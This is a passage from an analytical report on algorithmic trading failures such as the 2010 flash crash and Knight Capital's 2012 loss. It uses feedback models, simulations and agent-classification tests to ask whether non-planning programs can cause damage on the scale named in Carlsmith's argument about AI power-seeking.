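The trading loss also frightened off customers and trading partners. Knight Capital (2012) acknowledged in a notice about its rescue that the resulting cash shortage would have threatened its ability to operate if it had not acted immediately. On 6 August a group of financial firms, including Jefferies, Blackstone and the high-frequency trader Getco, invested $400 million. In return they received shares convertible into a 73% stake, which in effect gave them control, according to the Times Colonist's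 *Knight given lifeline after stock glitch*. Knight and Getco merged in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings, which later became part of the trading firm Virtu Financial.

### One faulty system or many working ones

Knight's loss was a single-system malfunction, in which one system departs from its design and causes harm. Power Peg's designers meant it to stop when an order was complete, and Knight had meant to remove it before August 2012. The 2010 crash was mainly an interaction failure, in which several systems cause harm by acting on one another, though each may be working as designed. The selling algorithm followed its 9% rule, and many trading firms' systems paused when prices moved too far, as their designers had intended.

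The distinction is less clear inside Knight's system. Allspaw quotes Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who told an SEC meeting in 2012 that in many accidents each component works as expected but the components interact in surprising ways. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also note that components can cause an accident without any of them failing. One could describe Knight's accident this way, since the flag and the old code each did what they were programmed to do. But Knight had a design for the whole router, and the router clearly departed from it. The stock market of 2010 had no comparable overall design, because thousands of traders had built its parts for their own purposes.

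In 2010, the selling algorithm sped up in response to other firms' trading. Knight's router needed other traders to accept its orders, but the harm could continue without any change in their behaviour. Min and Borch (2022) argue in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that a malfunction at one firm can still set off a wider crash, because other firms' programs react to the same market data. The SEC did not describe any such chain reaction on 1 August.

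The two cases therefore test the agentic planning criterion differently. The Knight case involves a single program, whose contribution to the harm is hardly in doubt. If it did not plan, the remaining question is whether a program like it could do harm on the scale that concerns Carlsmith. In the 2010 crash, it is much harder to say how much any one program contributed, and the danger came largely from how the programs affected one another. Someone could have correctly classified every program in that market as a planner or a non-planner and still not have foreseen the crash.

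## How do simple trading rules combine into a crash?

A trading rule that is harmless by itself can help cause a crash if it responds to falling prices in a way that pushes them down further. The result is a cascade, in which each automated response creates the condition that triggers the next. Some rules add to the cascade by selling, and others by taking buyers out of the market, which makes the same amount of selling move the price more.

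### Price impact and stop-loss orders

Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. It depends on the order book as well as the order, since the same sale moves the price much further when there are few offers to buy. Many models of financial contagion ignore the state of the order book. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) surveyed twelve of these models, and in every one the price or its logarithm falls in fixed proportion to the amount sold. Such a model cannot show liquidity disappearing during a crash, as it did in 2010.

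Stop-loss orders, which are orders to sell if the price drops, are the simplest way for a fall in price to cause more selling. Suppose a share trades at $100, and investors have left stop-loss orders for 10 shares at every cent below that. A fall of $1 triggers the sale of 1,000 shares. If selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by 50 cents, that fall triggers the sale of 500 more, which lowers the price by another 25 cents, and so on. In total, the price falls by $2, twice the original drop.

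The loop gain, *g*, is the further price fall caused, on average, by the automated response to each unit of fall. It is 0.5 in this example. If the first fall is *d* and *g* is below 1, then

total fall = d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g).

A 1% fall becomes 2% when *g* is 0.5, 5% when it is 0.8 and 10% when it is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the fall stops only when the sell orders run out or trading halts.

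The gain depends on liquidity, so it can rise even if nobody changes a trading rule. By 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the standing offers to buy E-minis were down to about 45% of their early-morning level. If price impact is inversely proportional to those offers, the same sales would have moved the price more than twice as far as in the early morning. A gain of 0.4 would have become 0.9, and a 1% shock would have grown to 10% instead of 1.7%.

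These gains are invented, and the simplified formula ignores the time between rounds and holds *g* constant. In a real market, *g* rises as buyers withdraw and falls when investors decide that prices are low enough to buy.

### Buyers who stop buying

Trading firms usually have an inventory limit, a cap on how much of a product they will hold. The limit protects the firm from ruin, but a firm that reaches it can turn from a buyer into a seller. The simulated market makers in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) have such a limit. When one reaches its limit, it cancels all its standing offers, sells at the market price until its holding is back at a safe level, and then stops trading for a while. If another market maker buys the contracts, that firm moves closer to its own limit.

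A firm may also withdraw its offers before it reaches a limit. Withdrawal adds no selling, but it makes other traders' sales move the price more. In the simulation by Paulin and colleagues, the buyers who could stop a fall are investors who trade on their own estimate of an asset's value. They stop placing orders if the price moves more than 70 steps in a minute, where a step is the smallest change the exchange allows, and return when the market settles.

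Some safeguards can have the same effect. When a share's price moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange switched that share to a slower mode to give new orders time to arrive. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) argue in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"?* that this may have made matters worse, because automated orders could go to other exchanges. The main market then lost liquidity, and the diverted orders could set off similar precautions elsewhere.

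### How a fall spreads

Arbitrage can carry a fall from one market to another. Lee and colleagues describe a simple arbitrage program that compares the price of an index with the total price of the shares in it. If the index is cheaper by more than a set margin, the program buys the index and sells the shares. Suppose a future on the index drops from 100 to 97 while the shares still cost 100. The program's purchases support the price of the future, but its sales push down the price of the shares. Arbitrageurs passed on the E-mini's fall this way on 6 May, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

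The program can also bring selling back to the market where the fall began. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, if the gap widens and the program's losses pass a threshold, initially 5%, it exits the trade and has to sell the futures it bought.

All these effects are stronger when many traders respond to the same signal in the same way. In a varied market, a price fall prompts some programs to sell and others to buy. Lee and colleagues had earlier simulated a market with one market maker, investors who placed random orders and programs that followed price trends. Once the trend-followers exceeded a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80% of participants, offers piled up on one side of the market during extreme moves and prices became erratic. That threshold is specific to the model and is not an estimate for any real exchange. The researchers found no direct link between the 2010 crash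 and high-frequency trading itself, and gave more weight to the similarity of the strategies.

### Selling in proportion to volume

The mutual fund company's algorithm in 2010 responded to trading volume instead of price. This created another loop, because its own sales and every resale of the contracts it had sold counted towards that volume.

Suppose that other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute and that the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the algorithm's own sale. If *V* is the volume in one minute, then

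volume in the next minute = 20,000 + 0.09kV.

With *k* = 5, the algorithm first sells 1,800 contracts, which account for 9,000 trades and raise the volume to 29,000. In the next minute it sells 2,610 and the volume rises to about 33,000. The increases get smaller, and volume settles at

20,000 / (1 − 0.09k),

or about 36,400 contracts a minute. The algorithm is then selling about 3,270 a minute, over 80% more than at the start, though no new buyer has come.

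If *k* is above about 11, 0.09*k* exceeds 1 and the selling rate has no steady level. With *k* = 12, the algorithm would sell 1,800 contracts in the first minute and about 16,000 in the seventh, and it would finish an order for 75,000 in the eighth. With *k* = 5 the order would take about 24 minutes, and at a constant 1,800 contracts a minute it would take 42. The feedback gives buyers less time to turn up, although the algorithm sells the same total.

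The example assumes that *k* and the other traders' volume stay constant and that all resales happen within the same minute. The real algorithm also may not have kept up with its target. The high-frequency traders' share of the trading implies that roughly 420,000 contracts were traded between 2:41 and 2:44. Nine per cent of that is about 38,000, more than the algorithm sold in the entire 13 minutes to 2:45, so the actual loop may have been weaker than the rule implies.

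### A reconstruction of 6 May

The combined effect of these rules is hard to calculate, so researchers use agent-based simulations. In these programs, many simulated traders follow their own rules and trade with one another, and their orders set the prices.

The simulation by Gao and colleagues models the E-mini market in steps of a tenth of a second. It contains market makers, traders who follow short or long price trends, traders who buy and sell at random, and fundamental traders, who buy when the price is below an estimate of the contract's value and sell when it is above. None of them can change strategy. The researchers adjusted seven settings until simulated prices had similar statistical properties to real ones, such as how often large changes occurred. For 6 May, they made these adjustments using only the morning's data, then added a seller that followed the 9% rule, starting at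 2:30 p.m.

For nearly 11 minutes, market makers absorbed the selling and the price fell by 2.6%. As volume rose, the seller sent larger orders. At 2:40:50 many market makers passed their inventory limits and started selling, mostly to other market makers, who then passed their own limits. The price fell by more than 4% in 90 seconds, to 1,053.5, close to the real low of 1,056. For a time there were no offers to buy. As the price dropped, fundamental traders wanted to buy more, and eventually bought enough to reverse the fall.

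Gao and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and ran the simulation repeatedly, measuring the largest price drop after 2 p.m.

| Setting | Effect on the size of the crash |
|---|---|
| Seller's share of volume | Larger shares made the crash worse up to about 5%, but made little difference beyond that |
| Inventory limit of each market maker | Higher limits made the crash worse up to about 8,000 contracts and milder beyond that |
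| Speed of fundamental traders | Faster trading made the crash smaller. If they could act as often as market makers, only a small shock remained |

The first result suggests that cutting the seller's share from 9% to 6% would hardly have helped. The order's total size was fixed, and once the price was low enough, fundamental traders could absorb the rest of it at any of these speeds. A higher inventory limit lets a market maker buy more before it turns into a seller, but also leaves it with more to sell. With very high limits, few firms ever reach them.

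The model's match with the real crash is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tuned the seller, the inventory limit and the fundamental traders' speed to get a realistic crash. Their seller had 120,000 contracts to sell, while the real one had 75,000. The model also sets the contract's value at each moment using a smoothed version of that day's real prices, so a recovery towards that value is partly built in.

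The contracts also went to different traders in the simulation than in the real market. In the simulation, market makers bought heavily in the first 11 minutes while fundamental traders' holdings barely changed. In the real market, fundamental buyers bought heavily before the pause, and high-frequency traders never held more than a few thousand contracts as a group. The model reproduces the price curve fairly well, but that doesn't show that the same sequence of trades produced the real one.

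### Fast traders

In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014) tested whether fast traders matter by removing them. Their slow traders either follow trends or trade based on an estimate of value, and tend to switch to whichever strategy has been more profitable. Each fast trader has its own threshold and becomes active only after the price has moved by more than that amount. It then randomly chooses to buy or sell, places its order close to the best available price and soon cancels whatever has not traded.

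The researchers simulated the market 50 times with fast traders and 50 times without, each run lasting 1,200 one-minute sessions. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. The runs with fast traders averaged 8.8 crashes each, and the runs without them had none. A large price move activated many fast traders at once, and crashes came when their orders happened to be concentrated on the selling side, even though none of them was betting on a fall. Faster order cancellation made crashes more frequent but shorter.

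The comparison shows that fast traders cause crashes in this model. But the crash rate is far too high for a real market. 1,200 minutes is about three days of trading on an American stock exchange, and major indices do not have several flash crashes a day.

### Contagion between assets

Paulin and colleagues studied how a crash in one asset can spread to others through investors' debts. They first simulated a single asset and a seller whose orders were a fixed percentage of the last minute's volume. They tried 77 combinations of that percentage and the time between orders, running each 100 times. Larger and more frequent orders made a crash more likely. For each time between orders, crashes almost never happened when the percentage was below a certain threshold.

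With orders for up to 9% of the last minute's volume placed about every 10 seconds, a crash followed roughly two minutes after selling began. This rule is much more aggressive than the one in 2010, because six orders a minute can add up to 54% of that volume. At that rate, selling and volume keep raising each other without leveling off, even if each contract changes hands only twice. Gao and colleagues avoided this by scaling each order to the time since the last one.

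The larger simulation had 50 assets and 50 funds that bought them partly with borrowed money. When a fund's debt grew too large relative to its own capital, the bank made a margin call, a demand that the fund reduce its debt at once. The fund then sold from all its holdings at the same time until the ratio was back to normal. These sales lowered prices, which reduced the capital of every other fund that held the same assets.

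Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own and borrows $3 million, and the bank acts if the ratio of debt to capital rises by more than 1%. A price fall of 0.25% costs the fund $10,000. This reduces its capital to $990,000 and raises the ratio from 3 to 3.03, so any further fall triggers a margin call. The researchers used these settings for a typically unstable market. After they forced a crash in one asset, crashes usually spread to others within minutes and nearly all the funds went bankrupt. When each fund borrowed only $1.50 for every dollar of its own, the market was typically stable. There was little middle ground between stable and unstable markets, as one would expect when the loop gain crosses 1.

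When funds borrowed moderately, holding many assets made them less likely to set off a chain of bankruptcies, because each fund's forced sales had less effect on any one price. But if a chain did start, it typically reached every fund. When funds borrowed heavily, holding more assets mainly gave the crash more ways to spread.

How fast the crash spreads depends heavily on the bank's 1% trigger, and Paulin and colleagues had no data on what real banks use. When they raised the trigger above 3%, the crash almost stopped spreading. They also assumed that funds had no spare cash, but they left out arbitrage, which would have given the crash another way to spread.

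### Traders with no intelligence

Most of these simulations draw on a 1993 experiment by the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder. According to Ladley's review of such models, they compared markets of graduate business students with markets of "zero-intelligence" programs. The programs named prices at random, except that they could not trade at a loss, so a buyer never offered more than the item was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than its cost. These markets still achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's rules accounted for most of this efficiency and that traders did not need to learn, or even to seek a profit.

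Later researchers disputed this. *Zero is Not Enough* argues that the results were artefacts of the experimental set-up, and that programs with a little machine learning behave much more like people. The original model also assumed that traders keep drawing new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this assumption and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, but that learning helps a great deal.

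These objections matter less for crashes. They show that random traders may be too simple to produce an efficient market, but a crash is a failure and may take less intelligence to produce. The traders simulated by Paulin and colleagues cannot forecast or adapt. They respond to a few inputs, such as recent volume and price changes and the balance of orders in the book, and their markets still crash.

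### What a simulated crash can show

The simulations show that systems following fixed rules can produce a crash together, even if none of them predicts anything. One working example would be enough to prove this, and there are several. Simulations also let researchers change one rule while holding the others constant, which nobody can do with the real crash of 6 May 2010. The results of these comparisons are more useful if they recur in models with different assumptions. For instance, a shortage of patient buyers makes crashes more likely or more severe across the simulations.

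Simulations are much weaker evidence about what caused a particular crash. Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts do not have the specifications of the programs trading on 6 May, and accept that their simulation is not the only possible explanation. Researchers usually check a model by comparing the statistical properties of its prices with those of real prices, but this test is easy to pass. Jacob Leal and colleagues' simulated market passed it both with and without fast traders, although only the version with fast traders had crashes.

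Crashes also don't require fixed rules. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) mathematically analyzes traders who learn from prices and choose the best orders according to their models, which are wrong. If the traders sufficiently underestimate how much their collective trading moves the price, and are uncertain enough about their initial information, they can cause a crash together. In some cases they all buy or sell at the same accelerating rate. A crash is therefore not in itself evidence that the programs involved were reactive.

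## Were these algorithms really not planning?

The mutual fund company's selling algorithm, Power Peg and ordinary stop-loss orders did not plan, even by Carlsmith's generous standard. Nobody outside the high-frequency trading firms can tell whether their programs did, because the code is secret. It is harder to judge whether a program plans when it applies a formula that somebody worked out by careful planning, or whether a market full of simple programs could, in principle, together form a planner.

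### From reflex to planner

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig sort programs by how they choose actions. They call anything that perceives and acts an agent, so even a very simple program counts. A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to its current input. For example, an automated taxi might brake whenever the car in front brakes.

A model-based reflex agent also keeps a record of things it cannot currently observe, such as the position of a car it has just overtaken. It updates the record with a model of how the world changes and what its own actions do. But it uses the model only to work out the present situation, not to look ahead, and then picks an action by rule as before.

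A goal-based agent uses its model to predict the results of different actions, and picks one that leads to its goal. A utility-based agent also scores the outcomes, so it can, for example, weigh speed against safety. Both are planners in Carlsmith's sense, and both are easier to correct than reflex agents. If it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi can adjust all its braking decisions from one new fact, that its brakes work less well, whereas somebody would have to rewrite many of a reflex taxi's rules.

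Trading programs call for one more grade, a rule that somebody computed in advance by planning.

| Grade | How the running program picks an action | Russell and Norvig's class |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Applies a rule to the current input | Simple reflex agent |
| Rule with memory | Applies a rule to the current input and a record of the past | Model-based reflex agent, if it updates the record with a model |
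| Rule computed in advance | Applies a schedule or formula that somebody derived by comparing predicted outcomes | Either kind of reflex agent |
| Planning while running | Predicts the outcomes of several actions and compares them | Goal-based or utility-based agent |

Computing every choice in advance is practical only for simple problems. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table listing the right move for every situation in chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries. With enough simplifying assumptions, though, some trading problems can be solved with a one-line formula.

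### A selling schedule

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, studied how to sell a large holding by a deadline. Selling quickly pushes the price down. Selling slowly is cheaper on average, but exposes the seller to random price moves for longer. The cost of a schedule is the difference between the holding's market value at the start and the money that the sales bring in. Each schedule has an expected cost, *E*, and a variance, *V*, which measures how uncertain the cost is. The best schedule is the one with the lowest value of

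E + λV,

where λ (lambda) measures how much the seller dislikes risk.

If price impact is proportional to the speed of selling, and each random price move is independent of earlier ones, the best schedule is

holding at time t = X sinh(k(T − t)) / sinh(kT).

Here *X* is the number of units at the start, *T* is the deadline, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. A larger *k* puts more of the sales near the start. For a seller who trades at short intervals, *k* is roughly √(λσ²/η), where σ (sigma) is the volatility of the price and η (eta) measures how much further the price temporarily drops when selling speeds up. Greater risk aversion or volatility speeds up the best schedule, and a larger price impact slows it.

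Suppose the mutual fund company had planned to sell its 75,000 contracts over five hours, with *k* equal to 0.5 per hour. It would have sold about 30,000 in the first hour, then 18,600, 11,800, 8,100 and 6,500. With no aversion to risk, it would have sold a steady 15,000 an hour.

The calculation is clearly lookahead, since it predicts the costs of possible schedules and selects the best. But it can all be done before the first sale, and the selling program then needs only a clock and a list of numbers. Almgren and Chriss call this a static strategy. They also proved that a seller who repeats the calculation halfway through will get the rest of the original schedule, because past price moves don't help predict later ones. In a market that fits these assumptions, a program that replanned every minute would sell exactly as much at each moment as one that followed the list.

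Almgren and Chriss found that even when prices follow trends, using those trends saves little, and the saving does not grow with order size. Large sellers therefore have only a weak reason to forecast prices as they trade. A later version of their model underlies many execution algorithms in use, according to *Optimal basket liquidation with finite time horizon for CARA investors*.

A program following such a schedule carries out a plan without responding to events. The 9% rule, by contrast, is a dynamic strategy in Almgren and Chriss's terms, because each order depends on information that arrives during the sale. But the rule does not compare outcomes, so it can respond to events every minute without planning.

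Almgren and Chriss warn that unexpected events can upset any optimal schedule, and advise sellers to watch the market and react quickly. On 6 May 2010, a static schedule would not have sped up as trading volume rose or slowed down as the buyers disappeared.

### A market maker's reference price

A market maker who already holds many shares should be less keen to buy another, because a fall in price would hurt more. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, work out how far this should change the prices that the market maker offers. Their reference price is

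r = s − qγσ²(T − t).

Here *s* is the midpoint between the market's best buying and selling prices, and *q* is the number of shares the market maker holds, which is negative for a short position. γ (gamma) is the market maker's aversion to risk, σ is again the price's volatility, *T* is the end of the trading period and *t* is the current time.

In one of their simulations, *s* starts at $100, σ is 2, γ is 0.1 and *T* is 1. At the start, a market maker with no shares would offer to buy at about $99.15 and sell at $100.85. If it held two shares, the reference price would be $99.20 and both offers would drop by 80 cents. The lower prices attract buyers and put off sellers, so the holding tends to return to zero.

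Avellaneda and Stoikov derive the formula by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end. At time *T*, the market maker's wealth is its cash plus the value of its shares at the midpoint price. Just before that, the price may move, or somebody may buy from or sell to the market maker, with chances that depend on the prices it offers. For each possible holding, the calculation finds the offers with the best expected result, allowing for risk. It then uses these results to do the same for the step before, and so on back to the start. In continuous time these steps become a differential equation, which they solve approximately. The approximation gives the same reference price as for a trader who simply holds the shares until *T*.

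The running program does not repeat any of this work. In the simulation, it calculates its offers from the formulas, checks whether anyone has traded, updates its holding and calculates again. Hummingbot's *Guide to the Avellaneda Stoikov Strategy* describes cryptocurrency trading software that applies the same model. Users can choose γ or let the software calculate it.

The formula accounts for the future only under certain assumptions, including constant volatility and no trend in the price. Suppose a program estimates volatility as it trades, and σ doubles to 4 during a crash. A market maker with two shares then lowers its reference price from $99.20 to $96.80, relative to a midpoint of $100, and so sells more eagerly at the worst time. The derivation covers a single market maker and does not cover the effect of many using the formula at once.

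Some strategies also include a forecast. Capponi, Figueroa-López and Yu (2021) derive a market-making strategy that accounts for predicted changes in an asset's underlying price. A program using it would make predictions as it ran, but it might still not plan. Predicting where the price is heading is different from predicting the result of each possible order. A formula can turn the forecast into offers without comparing any options, just as a reflex taxi could have a rule to drive slowly whenever rain is forecast.

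### Which programs planned?

A stop-loss order is a fixed rule whose only input is the price. The selling algorithm also needed a little memory, to track the last minute's volume and to count the contracts already sold so that it could stop at 75,000. Somebody may have chosen 9% after a calculation like Almgren and Chriss's, which would make it a rule computed in advance, but the public accounts do not mention such a calculation. The rule worked only if high volume meant willing buyers, and the algorithm had no way to detect that this was no longer true.

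Power Peg was originally a rule with memory, but it could no longer use that memory after Knight moved the counter. Russell and Norvig describe a similar fault in an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner that works in two squares and can sense dirt but not its own position. If its rule is to move left whenever its square is clean, it will try to move left forever when it is in a clean left-hand square. They note that simple reflex agents with incomplete information about their surroundings often cannot avoid such loops.

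High-frequency traders are much harder to classify. They tended to buy just before prices rose, which could come from forecasting, but Kirilenko and colleagues also discuss a simpler explanation, in which a fast program receives a signal and buys at out-of-date prices before slower traders can change them. This requires speed and a good signal, but the program doesn't need to compare possible futures.

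Kirilenko and colleagues compare their data with an economic model in which intermediaries foresee that the selling will end. These intermediaries hold off during the fall, buy as prices recover and resell later. On 6 May, high-frequency traders and market makers instead bought during the fall. They did not follow the model's far-sighted strategy, but a planner that looked only a few seconds ahead might have bought then too.

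A real firm could use a formula to set its offers, a fixed rule to limit its inventory and a separate program that planned. If some of these firms' programs did plan, the Flash Crash was not purely a failure of non-planning systems. Simulated crashes show only that such a failure can happen without planning. The Knight case is clearer, because one program, Power Peg, generated all the unwanted orders.

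### Would assuming a plan help to predict them?

Carlsmith's standard is whether we can justifiably predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a model and objectives. If the selling algorithm's objective had been a good price, we would expect it to slow down as the price collapsed, but it sped up. If its objective had been to finish quickly at any price, we would expect it to sell as fast as possible from the start, instead of waiting for other people's trades to raise its target. The objective that fits best is to sell 9% of the volume, which just restates the algorithm's rule.

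A thermostat also fits an objective of this kind, but Carlsmith does not count thermostats as planners. He emphasises planning partly because people are quick to describe simple devices as "trying" to do things, such as keep a house warm. It would be odd to say that a thermostat is planning to keep the house warm.

Stop-loss orders fail the test too. They are meant to limit an investor's losses, but a simple stop-loss order could sell a $40 share for a cent if no better bid remained. A planner with the same objective would not make that sale, because there would be almost nothing left to lose by holding the share.

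The precomputed schedule is harder to classify. In an ordinary market, one can predict its sales perfectly by assuming that it has a model of price impact and is minimising E + λV, so it might meet Carlsmith's predictive standard. But his definition requires a system to make plans as well as carry them out, and the selling program only carries out a plan. The difference would show in a crash, when a planner could revise the schedule but this program could not.

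### Would they act differently if their actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the whole rule that links observations to actions, if their actions affected the world differently. An algorithm that sells less when the price falls does not pass merely because its orders change, since the rule behind them stays the same.

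Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Going right gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gives it 30%. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

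If each contract sold on 6 May had moved the price ten times as far, but trading volume had been the same, the selling algorithm would have sent the same orders. Something close to this happened by accident at Knight, where Power Peg kept sending child orders after their effect had changed completely. Each one helped to fill a customer's order until that order was complete, and after that each one only added to Knight's unwanted positions.

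In the five-hour schedule, a fourfold increase in η would halve *k* and reduce the best first-hour sale from about 30,000 contracts to 20,000. The program following the old list would still sell 30,000, but anyone who redid the calculation with the new η would change the schedule. A program that measured its own price impact and recalculated the schedule while trading would pass the test. Some trading firms may well use programs like this.

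The crash was a rough version of the test for the high-frequency traders. As liquidity vanished, their sales probably moved the price much further than usual, yet Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the firms' trading and prices did not change, as one would expect from fixed rules. However, the fall lasted only a few minutes, and the programs may not have had time to detect the change in liquidity. A planner with a very short horizon might also have found that the same trades were still best.

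A program that fails this test may still be able to plan. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) are not agents once training ends, because they no longer adapt. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner, but on a strict reading of the test, even AlphaGo might fail if somebody changed the rules of Go without giving it the new ones.

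A fairer question is whether programmers could give the program the new information. They could replace AlphaGo's model of the rules, and its search would then consider different moves, though it might play badly until it had more training. The selling algorithm's published rule has no input for the fact that sales now move the price further, so programmers would have to write a different rule.

### Did the planning lie with the designers?

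Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat and its designers together can form an agent. If someone turned the heater into a cooler, an existing thermostat would switch it on at the wrong times, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple systems often comes from the process that created them.

The mutual fund company and its algorithm fit this description. FOW reports that Waddell & Reed said trades of this size "normally are absorbed easily in the market". People at the company therefore had a view about what a large sale would do, even though the algorithm had none. If they had held a different view, they could have chosen a more cautious method, as they did on the earlier occasion, when they took price and time into account.

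The foresight behind these algorithms was human, so it does not support the claim that AI planning caused the harm. At Knight, the harm did not even follow from the designers' plan, since nobody meant Power Peg to run that day. Human planners can also be too slow to correct a running program, as Knight's staff were.

The answer is less reassuring if a machine designed the trading rule, because the machine may have planned even if the rule does not. Under Kenton and colleagues' proposed test, a reinforcement learning process can be an agent even though the program it produces is not. An AI system could plan a trading strategy, write it down as a simple formula and stop running before anyone used it. Anyone who inspected only the trading program would miss that planning.

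### Could the market as a whole have been planning?

Carlsmith explicitly allows for a planner made of many parts that do not plan. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic estimates the reward that each possible action would bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions without needing a model of their consequences. Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst who treats only the critic as an agent can wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world. If the analyst treats the two parts as a single system, its influence on the world is clearly goal-directed.

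For a market to plan, some part or combination of parts would have to represent what different patterns of trading would lead to, rate the results, and influence orders accordingly. Trading programs did affect one another through prices and volumes on 6 May, but these signals mostly reflected trades and offers that other traders had already made. No known mechanism compared a crash with the alternatives and steered the market towards it.

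It is also hard to name an objective that the crash would have served. Prices recovered within minutes, and the recovery looks more like the pursuit of a target than the fall does. But individual buyers thinking prices were too low would be enough to explain the recovery, without any plan at the level of the market.

The test that Kenton and colleagues propose gives a similar answer. Even if a 5% fall in the E-mini would have bankrupted several large banks, the selling algorithm and the stop-loss orders would have sent the same orders at the same prices and volumes, because the banks' solvency was not among their inputs.

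People in the market might have acted differently, and some did look ahead that afternoon. Some firms predicted that their trades might be cancelled and withdrew from the stock market to avoid this, which helped cause the second collapse. Planning therefore contributed to the crash, but each firm was planning to protect itself.

Over longer periods, markets can look more like planners. If traders expect a bad harvest, the price of wheat rises in advance, and people store more of it. Much of this foresight comes from people. Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, so an efficient result does not prove that there was planning. In the crash, recent changes in prices, volumes or a firm's own holdings can explain each automated order. Adding a market-wide plan would not help to predict any of these orders.

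## How much damage have such failures done, and what stopped them?

The losses often quoted for the crash of 6 May 2010 (a trillion dollars) and the Knight accident ($460 million) measure different things, so the crash did not necessarily do two thousand times as much harm.

### Four measures of harm

The trillion dollars lost in the 2010 flash crash, most of which soon came back, was a fall in market value. A company's market value is the price at which its shares last traded multiplied by the number of shares. If a company has 500 million shares and somebody sells 100 of them at $39 each instead of $40, its market value drops by $500 million, though the seller receives only $100 less. The other shareholders lose money only if they sell before the price recovers.

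The second measure is the money that moves between traders. Someone who sold a $40 share for $25 during the crash lost $15, and the buyer gained $15 once the price recovered. There is no official total for 2010, but we can estimate a rough ceiling. According to the regulators' joint report, the 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were worth about $56 billion, and over 98% of them changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. If all of those sales had been 10% too cheap, and sellers had received nothing for the rest, buyers would have gained around $7 billion, less than 1% of a trillion dollars. The true amount was probably far lower.

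This ceiling leaves out the E-mini. The mutual fund company was selling about $4.1 billion of E-minis, so each 1% reduction in its average sale price cost it about $41 million, which went to the buyers.

The third measure is the loss to one firm, such as Knight's $461.1 million. Much of that loss was also a transfer to the traders on the other side of the router's orders. Adding the fall in Knight's market value to the trading loss would count much of the same money twice.

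The final measure is lasting economic loss, meaning goods and services that people never produce because of the failure. A crash could cause such a loss by making investors wary, so that companies pay more to raise money and build less. Gbenga Ibikunle, a professor of finance, writes in International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) that high-frequency trading affects firms' financing costs and investment decisions, though not uniformly. Those findings cover high-frequency trading in general and don't measure the loss from any single crash.

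| Measure | 6 May 2010 | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Market value briefly lost | About $1 trillion | No published total |
| Money moved between traders | At most about $7 billion in shares and funds, plus an unknown amount in E-minis | Much of Knight's loss, plus unknown gains and losses among other traders |
| Loss to one firm | About $41 million to the mutual fund company for each 1% shortfall in price | $461.1 million |
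| Lasting loss to the economy | No official estimate, but probably small because prices recovered so quickly | Probably far less than Knight's loss |

### Comparison with Carlsmith's trillion dollars

The fourth premise of Carlsmith's argument uses "over $1 trillion of damage", in 2021 dollars, as a rough standard for high-impact power-seeking. Adjusted for inflation, the $1 trillion figure for the 2010 crash is about $1.2 trillion, so the crash may seem to meet that standard.

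The 2010 figure does not satisfy the premise, because the premise is about damage and the figure is a change in prices that lasted minutes. For comparison, going without $1 trillion for half an hour would cost about $3 million at an interest rate of 5% a year. Some people lost much more than their share of that because they sold at the bottom, but other people gained what they lost.

Carlsmith's figure also covers the combined damage from many systems, possibly over many years. A crash that cost a trillion dollars in lost output would match it only in size, because his premise is limited to damage from power-seeking. But anyone who thinks non-planning systems are as dangerous as planners would need a case with real damage on that scale, and the 2010 crash did not cause that much.

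### Other cascades

Automated or rule-based trading played a part in each of the following cases, though its importance varied.

| Case | Size | Time to the extreme | Recovery | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 19 October 1987 | Dow down about 22% | One day | Over half within two days, but the August peak not until 1989 | Promise of credit from the Federal Reserve, and companies buying their own shares |
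| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points | About 6 minutes | About 6 minutes | No halt and no clear cause |
| US funds, 24 August 2015 | Some funds down over 20%, with the S&P 500 down about 5% at the opening | Minutes | Mostly within about an hour | Return of arbitrageurs as more shares opened |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Down about 9% against the dollar | About a minute | Mostly within about 10 minutes | Return of buyers, with no halt in the main currency market |
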